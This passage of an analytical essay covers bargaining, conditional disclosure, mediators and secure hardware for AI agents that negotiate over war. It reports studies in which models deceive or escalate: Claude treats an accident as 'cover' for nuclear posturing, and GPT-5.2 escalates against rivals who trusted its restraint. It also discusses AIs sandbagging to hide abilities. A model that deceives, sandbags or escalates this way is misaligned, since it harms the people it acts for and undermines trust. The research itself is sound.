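Other splits work too. If a strong responder gets x and a weak one gets 20, the proposer averages 88 − 0.4x. The proposer therefore gains if x is below 70, and a strong responder gains if x is above 50.

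DiGiovanni and Clifton use a different split, in which each side's share equals its chance of winning, so a strong responder gets 60 and a weak one gets 30. This deal is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one side without being worse for the other. But the proposer would still rather not sign it, because its average payoff is 58 under the deal and 60 if it risks war. Compared with risking war, the deal gives the proposer 10 more when the responder is strong and 10 less when the responder is weak, and weak responders are more common.

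### What conditional disclosure makes possible

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general result about players who act through commitment devices. All players submit their devices at the same time. Each device is a rule that determines what its owner does and discloses, depending on which devices the other players submitted.

Suppose the players have a plan that would give player i an average payoff of xᵢ(tᵢ) when its type is tᵢ. The plan has to be feasible, and for every player and every type it has to satisfy

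xᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ max E[uᵢ(t, aᵢ, τ)].

The right-hand side is the most that player i could secure if the others punished it. Here t is everyone's types, uᵢ is player i's payoff, aᵢ is the action it chooses in reply, and τ is the punishment, which the others must be able to carry out without knowing player i's type. E is an average over what player i doesn't know about the others. By the theorem, any plan that meets these conditions, including every efficient one, can be an equilibrium. No equilibrium gives any player less than the right-hand side.

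The proof uses devices that disclose only to players who have submitted the agreed device. If everyone has, they all learn one another's types and carry out the plan. If one player has submitted a different device, the others disclose nothing to that player and punish it, so it gains nothing by switching. Each device checks which devices the others have submitted, not what those devices would do. This avoids a loop in which each player's decision depends on the other's.

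When a player deviates from the plan, the others have to withhold their private information from it, or the punishment may be too weak. Suppose the proposer won't sign, and the responder punishes it by refusing every offer. They then go to war, and the proposer averages 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48. If it knew where the depot was, it would attack that too and average 53, and the responder would lose another 15. DiGiovanni and Clifton contrast their devices with earlier ones by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, which can sustain fewer deals because they disclose unconditionally and so leave the punisher open to exploitation.

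The theorem does not guarantee a fair deal. The deal that gives the proposer 58 can be an equilibrium because 58 is above the proposer's minimum of 48, even though the proposer would get 60 from ordinary bargaining. The proposer can't avoid this by declining to commit, because the responder's device can punish that too.

The responder is vulnerable in the same way. The proposer could commit to offering nothing and attacking one of the two possible places at random unless the responder signs. The attack would lower the proposer's payoff by 2.5 on average and the responder's by 7.5, so a strong responder that refused would get only 42.5. A deal that gave it 43 could then be an equilibrium, even though the responder's reservation value was 50 before the threat. So although conditional disclosure stops the proposer from exploiting what it learns, the proposer can still exploit its power to make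 commitments.

### A program that reveals if the other side does

The devices in the theorem cooperate only with the exact devices in the plan. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a computer program that judges other programs by their behaviour. They built on Caspar Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Without that chance, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

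The new program has to decide whether to disclose as well as how to act. With two players, it works roughly like this:

- To decide how to act, it runs the other program to see whether that program discloses. If not, it punishes the other player.
- If the other program does disclose, it checks how that program acts, and keeps to the plan only if the other does too.
- To decide whether to disclose, it runs both parts of the other program, and normally discloses only if the other would disclose and keep to the plan.
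- With a small probability ε, it discloses without checking. It may also keep to the plan without checking how the other acts, but only if the other has disclosed.

Both programs use a shared random signal to decide when to skip the checks, so they skip them together. The signal does not reveal how many simulations deep a program is. If it did, a program could cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real negotiation. Two copies of DiGiovanni and Clifton's program always disclose to each other and keep to the plan.

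Skipping the checks leaves the program slightly exploitable. A cheat can gain at most

U × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where U is the largest payoff any player could get. If ε is 1%, this is about 2% of U, or roughly 2 in the running example. A smaller ε would reduce the exposure but take more computing. The simulations are sure to stop only once the signal says to skip the checks at two levels in a row, which takes about 10,000 levels on average when ε is 1%. The program also occasionally punishes a counterpart that would have cooperated.

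### Confiding in a mediator

The two sides could instead talk to a mediator that recommends terms without passing on what it has heard. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator that cannot enforce its recommendations. This mediator has to get the facts from parties that have a reason to lie and cannot prove their claims, whereas Erdogan and colleagues gave their AI mediators exact values.

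In their model, each side privately knows whether it is strong or weak. Suppose the prize is 100, war destroys 20 of it, and each side has a two-thirds chance of being strong. Two evenly matched sides get 40 each from fighting, while a strong side fighting a weak one gets 80 and the weak side gets nothing. Simply proposing an even split would fail, because a strong side expects about 53 from fighting, more than the 50 it would get from the split.

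The mediator hears each side in private. With these numbers, the policy that prevents the most wars is as follows.

| What the sides tell the mediator | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both are weak | Recommends an even split |
| One is strong and one is weak | Recommends 80 for the strong side five times in six, and an even split otherwise |
| Both are strong | Recommends an even split one time in four, and otherwise quits, which leads to war |

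The mediator quits in some cases, and sometimes hides a weak side's weakness, to discourage weak sides from claiming to be strong. A strong side that knows its opponent is weak will accept no less than 80. If claiming strength always brought 80 against a weak opponent, more weak sides would be tempted to lie, and the mediator would have to quit more often to deter them. By sometimes recommending an even split instead, the mediator lowers the strong side's average share against a weak opponent to 75.

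A strong side accepts the even split because, given the mediator's policy, the chance that its opponent is weak is only 25%, so fighting would yield 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50, no more than the split. War follows a third of the time, compared with 40% under the best arrangement in which the two sides tell each other their strength directly and honestly.

Hörner and colleagues prove that such a mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. In the example, an arbitrator would give a strong side 75 against a weak one. Those terms would reveal the opponent's weakness, so the strong side would rather fight for 80 if it could. But the mediator must keep the sides' secrets and be willing to quit when its policy requires it, even though quitting means war. The mediator's advantage over direct talks also depends on what is secret. Fey and Ramsay found no such advantage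 when the sides were unsure only about each other's costs of war.

The policy did less well with real people. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), pairs of subjects divided a resource after sending messages either to each other or to a computer running the best mediation policy. Subjects were more honest with the computer, especially about being weak, but they reached peace no more often.

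One reason is that hiding weakness works only if everyone tells the truth. In the example, suppose one weak side in ten claims to be strong. A strong side offered an even split then has a 26% chance of facing a weak opponent. Fighting would yield it about 50.4, so it should refuse the split. Casella and colleagues found that subjects' departures from the theory only slightly reduced their individual payoffs but made conflict considerably more common.

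### Proving one fact and nothing else

A mediator can also betray a secret. Goethe once wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a poem, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked for a bid. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells the story and shows how cryptography could replace the lawyer.

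They use zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe these as proofs that share no knowledge beyond the validity of a claim. Applied to the running example, the method of Canetti and colleagues has three steps:

1. The proposer sends a string of numbers that fixes its terms without showing them. It also proves that the terms have some property, for example that no responder would do better by fighting.
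2. The responder reveals its type.
3. The proposer announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the terms it fixed at the start.

The proposer can therefore commit first without revealing its own secrets. This can matter because open terms may reveal them. For example, a buyer who sees a seller's price may be able to work out the seller's costs. Like the encryption in a web browser, the method assumes that certain calculations are too hard for anyone to carry out, and it has a tiny chance of failure.

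These proofs concern the proposer's terms, not the responder's army. Proving a physical fact without revealing anything else requires a physical method. Nuclear inspectors, for example, have to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Some proposed systems measure the warhead and hide the results inside electronics, which someone could tamper with or spy on. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* proposes firing neutrons at the warhead and, in effect, measuring only differences, so that the equipment never records the sensitive information. Philippe and colleagues explain that this approach compares the warhead with a template.

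A similar test would be much harder to devise for an army, whose strength depends on its training, supplies and plans.

### Letting copies inspect each other

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest another option for AI agents, in which each could place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code, work out what their commitments imply, and report only the resulting actions and any information the commitments allow them to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. The proposer could learn that the responder is strong, for example, without learning where the depot is.

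*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for inventors, who often cannot interest an investor without explaining their idea and risking its theft. AI agents for both parties negotiate inside secure hardware, which releases the invention and the payment together if they agree and deletes everything if they don't. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the investor could take the idea without paying, the inventor would keep it secret and get 40. Under the proposal, if they split the gain of 60 evenly, the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30.

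Stephenson and colleagues also calculate the value of the most valuable secret such hardware can protect from its own providers. Suppose each provider that joins a theft has a 10% chance of detection. A secret held by one provider is safe only if it is worth at most a ninth of the penalty for theft. If five providers would have to collude, it is safe up to about 3.5 times the penalty each would face. A secret that could decide a war may be worth more than any penalty a hardware company could pay. Outsiders may also attack the hardware. Secure hardware can sign a statement identifying the code it ran, but Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers.

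Secure hardware is of little use if the agents running in it don't trust it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models act for inventors and scored how much each model revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. None of the models was running in secure hardware, and the researchers varied only what the models were told.

| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
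|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure | 0.45 |
| The environment is secure, and a technical check passes | 0.47 |
| The environment is secure, but a technical check fails | 0.09 |

The models revealed more when given an unproven claim that they were safe, which an opponent could exploit. All ten revealed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven revealed more than they had with the claim alone and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park found that AI players formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under this kind of protection.

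### How to know that a copy is real

The copy in the box might be fake, so the other side could ask to read the code directly from the machine it is negotiating with, which would make substituting a different program harder. But the machine's owner might have other systems elsewhere, including some it will switch on only after the deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that even with a true copy, separately trained AI systems may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

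Giving the copies the power to carry out the deal solves part of the problem. In the scheme for inventors, the payment goes through as soon as both agents accept, so neither has to predict whether the other's owner will keep a promise. This works for money and data, which the box can control, but not for a promise to leave a depot alone, unless the box also controls the weapons.

Even a genuine program can give false information. A weak responder could give its copy false records of a strong army, and the copy would then report in good faith that the responder is strong. The proposer could read the copy's code to see how it reasons, but would still need outside evidence, such as measurements by inspectors, to check whether its records are true.

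### Enforcing a promise not to use what one learns

In the deal that gives a strong responder 55, the proposer promises not to attack the depot, although attacking would still gain it 5. A deposit could make the promise credible. Suppose the proposer leaves 15 with a third party, which will pay it to the responder if the proposer attacks. An attack would then cost the proposer 10 overall and leave the responder no worse off. But both sides have to trust whoever holds the deposit, and someone has to establish who carried out the attack, which could be difficult after sabotage. Similarly, the cryptographic method exposes a proposer that departs from its terms, but someone else still has to punish the proposer.

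The proposer could also be made to forget what the responder discloses. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine two countries that each send a general to inspect the other's bases. The generals negotiate a settlement based on what they have seen and then forget it, so neither can use it to plan an attack. People can't forget on demand, but an AI inspector running in secure hardware might. It could report that the responder is strong, and the hardware could then delete the inspector along with its knowledge of what it saw. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that a computer agent could keep a hidden copy of the information unless the technology prevented it.

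The party that forgets can benefit too. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a seller meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at the same amount both days, and that amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. If the seller remembers the first day, it charges 30 then, and 60 on the second day if the customer bought. Customers with values between 30 and 60 refuse to buy on the first day to get the lower price on the second. The seller's total revenue over the two days averages 45. If it could commit to forgetting, it would charge 50 each day and its total revenue would average 50.

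### What the terms reveal, and who commits first

Even if the inspector forgets everything, the deal itself may reveal the secret. Anyone who sees a responder settle for 20, including a hostile neighbour, can infer that the responder is weak. To hide this, the proposer would have to offer both types the same terms. A strong responder accepts nothing below 50, so the proposer would keep at most 50 instead of averaging 66. Canetti and colleagues likewise note that an outcome alone can reveal much about the hidden terms.

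The parties also have to agree on a plan before committing to it. Otherwise their commitments may clash, as incompatible refusal rules do. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program does not solve this problem, because it can cooperate with differently written programs only if they are designed for the same plan.

If one side can commit first and the other sees its commitment, they avoid this clash, but the order affects the division. A proposer that goes first can promise a strong responder 51, whereas a responder that goes first can commit to disclosing only if the proposer promises 69, and to fighting otherwise if it is strong. The proposer would average 60.4 by agreeing, slightly more than the 60 it gets by risking war. In the cryptographic method, the proposer always goes first, which protects the responder's secrets but lets the proposer choose 51.

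## Would AI systems withhold information that would prevent a war?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most of what people can, might be able to copy itself, let a rival inspect the copy, and bind itself to a treaty more firmly than any government can. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, ask whether such systems would still fight wars that both sides would rather avoid. Such a war could start because an AI hides its strength for fear of what else disclosing it would reveal.

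### The argument for secrecy

An AI would have good reason to withhold information that could prevent a war if five things were true:

1. Disclosure would remove the uncertainty that makes war worth risking.
2. The AI can prove what it discloses.
3. It cannot prove the relevant facts without revealing others.
4. The other side could exploit those other facts and cannot bind itself not to.
5. The AI expects to lose more from exploitation than it would gain from peace.

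If disclosure would not stop the war, or the AI could not prove its claims, withholding the information would make no difference. The AI would have much less reason to withhold it if it could prove its strength without revealing anything else, or could trust the other side not to exploit whatever else it revealed.

### Whether disclosure would prevent the war

In the running example, proof of strength always prevents war unless a weak point gets in the way, because the proposer then knows what to offer. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, doubts that conflicts between AI systems and humanity would be so simple. He expects the two sides to misjudge their chances because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the war would involve new kinds of weapons. He adds that AIs and humans may analyse the same information very differently. If so, sharing every fact might not make their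 estimates agree, because Harsanyi's argument that it would applies only to fully rational parties.

Goldstein also expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, which would create the commitment problem that Fearon described for rising powers. Disclosure could make this problem worse. Suppose a weak responder is training a system that will make it strong within a year, and it cannot credibly promise to stop. If it proves this to the proposer, the proposer would rather fight now than settle with a strong responder later, so the responder would have been safer saying nothing.

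Information also cannot produce a settlement if neither side will give ground. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender. None of them ever chose one, even when losing.

Payne's simulation also occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew this was an accident. Disclosing the accident might have calmed a crisis, but in several games Claude treated the rival's ignorance as an advantage. In one, it reasoned that the accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". The models could not prove that a move was accidental, however, so the rival would have had little reason to believe an honest explanation.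 The games show that a model may try to exploit such a secret, but they don't show that disclosing it would have kept the peace.

Payne concludes that being believed can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible but played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear alerts and posturing. One game per pair is thin evidence, but the results are consistent with credibility preserving peace only when each side's beliefs about the other are reassuring.

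### What an AI could prove, and what else it would reveal

An AI can hide an ability by performing badly on purpose, but it cannot necessarily fake one that it lacks. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) builds this asymmetry into a general model of dealing with AI agents. A good test result therefore proves that a system is at least that capable, which is what a strong responder needs to prove. An AI would find it much harder to prove that it lacks a dangerous ability, because a poor result could be deliberate. Iraq had similar difficulty proving that it had no weapons programmes.

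Intentions are harder to prove than abilities. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the 2022 series, Clifton imagines an AI with an explicit utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. Such an AI might be able to prove how much it values peace relative to war. Today's neural networks contain no such formula, and Goldstein lists the difficulty of interpreting them as a likely cause of war.

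Clifton describes a problem like the depot problem, in which an agent that proves its military strength may also reveal a secret military technology. He expects the agent to reveal its strength if it can do so without revealing the technology, but accepts that this may be difficult. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building agents in modules, so that an agent could show the code for its strategy while keeping the code for its private information hidden.

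### Whether the other side would take advantage

Payne's games offer some evidence that rivals exploit a known weakness of character. When the games had no deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Opponents believed it, concluded that they could safely escalate, and beat it in all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games. Near the deadline, it sometimes escalated sharply against opponents that were relying on its reputation for restraint. A rival that acts on what it has learned about an AI can therefore make a serious mistake if the AI behaves differently under pressure.

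AI agents that haggled over prices were much less reliable at exploiting what they knew. In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, untrained agents that knew the other side's limit usually got no better price as a result. Taking advantage of a restrained opponent may be easier, because it only requires pushing harder.

Secrecy also carries risks for an AI that reasons imperfectly, because an agent that hides its limit may leave itself open to errors that full information would have prevented. Erdogan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept deals that would have lost it money, even though it knew its own value or cost. It did so in 8 of 90 negotiations when the agents had the least information, in 5 of 90 when they had somewhat more, and in none when both sides knew both limits. The researchers' safeguards blocked all 13 deals.

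The other side may also be unable to make a binding commitment, since secure hardware can enforce a payment but not a promise not to attack a fuel depot. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes many results on credible commitment and mutual transparency as still very theoretical, and calls for practical mechanisms that would let agents trust one another.

### Weighing the loss against the gain

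An AI that cares only about its average payoff should disclose if

s × w × C > R + V.

Here w is the chance of war if the party with the information stays silent, C is the total cost of war to both sides, and s is that party's share of what peace saves if it discloses. R is the information rent it expects to lose by disclosing, which is the chance that the two sides would have settled anyway multiplied by how much better its deal would then have been if it had stayed silent. V is the expected harm from any weak points it reveals.

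Suppose an AI negotiates for a responder with a strong army and doesn't know how the proposer rates that army. It sees a 40% chance that the proposer will offer too little and start a war, and a 60% chance that the proposer will overrate the army slightly and offer 62. If the AI proves the army's strength, the two sides will split the gain from peace evenly and the responder will get 60.

War reduces the two sides' combined payoff by 20, so the left side of the inequality is 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 4. Disclosure also means giving up a 60% chance of an extra 2, so R is 1.2. If the AI can show the army without showing the fuel depot, V is zero and it should disclose. Disclosure raises the responder's average payoff from 57.2 to 60.

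Now suppose the inspectors would also find the depot and the proposer would attack it, so the responder would lose 15. The right side becomes 16.2, and the responder would average only 45 after disclosing, so the AI should stay silent and accept a 40% chance of war.

| | Gain from avoiding war | Rent lost | Harm from weak point | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI can show the army alone | 4 | 1.2 | 0 | Disclose |
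| Inspection also exposes the depot | 4 | 1.2 | 15 | Stay silent |

Methods that make leaks unlikely can reverse the second result, since the AI should disclose if the chance that the proposer finds and attacks the depot is below about 19%. A more destructive war can also reverse it. If the odds of war stayed the same and both sides bore its costs equally, disclosure would be worthwhile once war cost more than 81 in total, even if the responder was sure to lose the depot. But the odds would probably change, because a proposer facing a costlier war makes safer offers, so w tends to fall as C rises. An AI can therefore have little reason to disclose when a war would be very destructive, because that war seems unlikely to happen.

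### Unable or unwilling to disclose

If Clifton is right, AIs that can disclose information conditionally and make commitments will not go to war because one side withheld information. An agent may refuse to disclose unconditionally because it can't or because it has no incentive to, as in the case of the depot. But DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that agents that can disclose conditionally and make commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available. Clifton infers that a failure to disclose conditionally "must be due to its infeasibility".

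Agents don't necessarily play an efficient equilibrium when one exists, so this inference doesn't follow. Suppose the proposer in the running example submits a program that offers 20 regardless of what the responder's program does, and the responder submits one that discloses nothing and accepts any offer that meets its limit. Neither can gain by changing its program alone. The proposer's program would still offer 20 if the responder offered to prove its strength in return for a better deal, and the responder's program would supply no proof even if the proposer promised 55 for it. A strong responder therefore fights, although both sides could have used conditional disclosure.

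Clifton includes this possibility in his full list of the causes of conflict, but he thinks it unlikely. He compares it to the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters each settle for a hare because neither expects the other to help catch a stag. Rational hunters who can talk to each other should be able to agree to hunt the stag. The proposer and the responder could likewise agree to submit better programs, and they probably would with only one sensible deal available.

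However, a strong responder may demand 69 in exchange for proving its strength, while the proposer refuses to promise more than 51. Clifton would classify the resulting war as miscoordination rather than a problem of private information. But the responder could have prevented the war by accepting 51 and proving its strength, and it chose to withhold the proof in the hope of a better deal.

Clifton also gives three reasons why AGIs might fail to use their advantages:

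- **Pressure early in AI development.** Designing a more transparent successor may be slow and difficult, and a system that takes the time to do so could fall dangerously behind its rivals.
- **Missing capabilities.** AI systems may be able to start a destructive war before they can redesign themselves or examine a rival's inner workings. In that case they may be little better than humans at avoiding one.
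- **Limits of computation.** A complex civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that others could discover it only by running expensive simulations. They might also be unable to check that the information they received was true.

Progress in AI could supply the missing capabilities, perhaps quite soon, but it might never remove the limits of computation. A system under the early pressure could become transparent but judges the delay too risky, so this is really another case of unwillingness rather than inability.

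*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also gives reasons for both hope and worry. AI systems could search through many more possible settlements than people can, monitor agreements, and mediate. Systems built from the same underlying model may reason about one another more easily. But the rivalries that cause conflicts also encourage each side to use AI to gain an advantage. Better tools may do harm before they are good enough to solve the problem. Clifton warns that a modest improvement in the ability to make credible commitments could lead to more threats, and to greater losses when the threateners carry them out.

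### Who decides what an AI reveals

For now, AI systems mostly act for people, who can decide what the systems keep secret. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training language models to disclose information selectively, in the interest of the person they represent. The trained agents leaked less information, and a check of 500 replies from each model, before and after training, suggested that they did not mislead people more often. The benchmark left out cases where the law requires disclosure, such as an applicant's earlier visa refusals.

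A loyal AI agent would weigh the risks of disclosure as its principal does. If it worked for a ruler who feared inspectors as Saddam Hussein did, it would keep his secrets even if his country would gain far more from peace.

Governments may also ask AI systems whether to cooperate with inspections or limits on weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise states in 25 arms-control scenarios. GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro advised against cooperating in 72% and 69% of their answers, while ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-5.2 advised cooperating in 59% and 56%. Aggression alone doesn't explain this reluctance, because Gemini recommended avoiding escalation more often than any other model in a separate set of crises.

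The models could choose only between cooperating and not cooperating. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the prompts and let the models reject both options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on conditions. The sample is tiny and the scenarios were not specifically about disclosing secrets, but a model that refuses an unconditional agreement may be willing to accept a conditional one.

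### Systems that cannot keep a secret

Some AI systems will have little choice about what they reveal. If a rival already has a system's weights, or can read its reasoning as it works, the system has lost most of its information rent and the rival can already search for its weak points. Both losses from disclosure in the inequality are then close to zero, so the system should offer any further proof that would make war less likely.

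A system may also give away secrets that its owner meant it to keep. *Trilemma* (2026) studied AI agents that represented employees in deciding who would do which task. The agents knew of a private wish to avoid working with a colleague called Bob, and had been told not to disclose personal information. Of 135 agents that tried to get a different task, 41 revealed the wish anyway, usually to explain why they couldn't take the first one. In all 38 cases where the researchers read an agent's reasoning, the agent had given way to procedural pressure, such as a coin flip, an approaching deadline or a direct yes-or-no question. An opponent might use similar pressure to extract a reservation value.

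*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had agents with private information trade in markets and post public comments. Telling the agents to act strategically barely changed how much they held back, but showing them the history widened the gap between their private notes and public comments and made them more deceptive. So an owner cannot assume that an AI will disclose or withhold exactly what the owner intends.

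### Building systems that cannot disclose

A designer who fears exploitation can build a system that others cannot read. Suppose she has to choose between an opaque system and one that always reveals its owner's strength. The transparent system gains 2.8 on average when it represents the strong responder above and can show the army without revealing anything else. But if it represents a weak responder in a dispute where the proposer would have offered 50, it reveals the weakness and gets only 30 from an even split, 20 less than the offer. If more than about one dispute in eight is of this second kind, she does better with the opaque system.

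If a system could choose when to disclose, its silence might count against it, whereas nobody can infer anything from an opaque system's silence. Ali and colleagues show that a party with this choice may end up worse off than if it had no evidence to give, even though having the choice looks better than either full transparency or opacity.

The designer's choice blurs Clifton's line between being unable and being unwilling to disclose. When a war threatens, an opaque system may benefit from proving its strength but have no way to do so. Disclosure is then infeasible, as Clifton says, but it is infeasible because someone chose secrecy years earlier. Rival designers might all prefer to build transparent systems if the others did too, but they would have to agree on this before they could inspect what the others were building.
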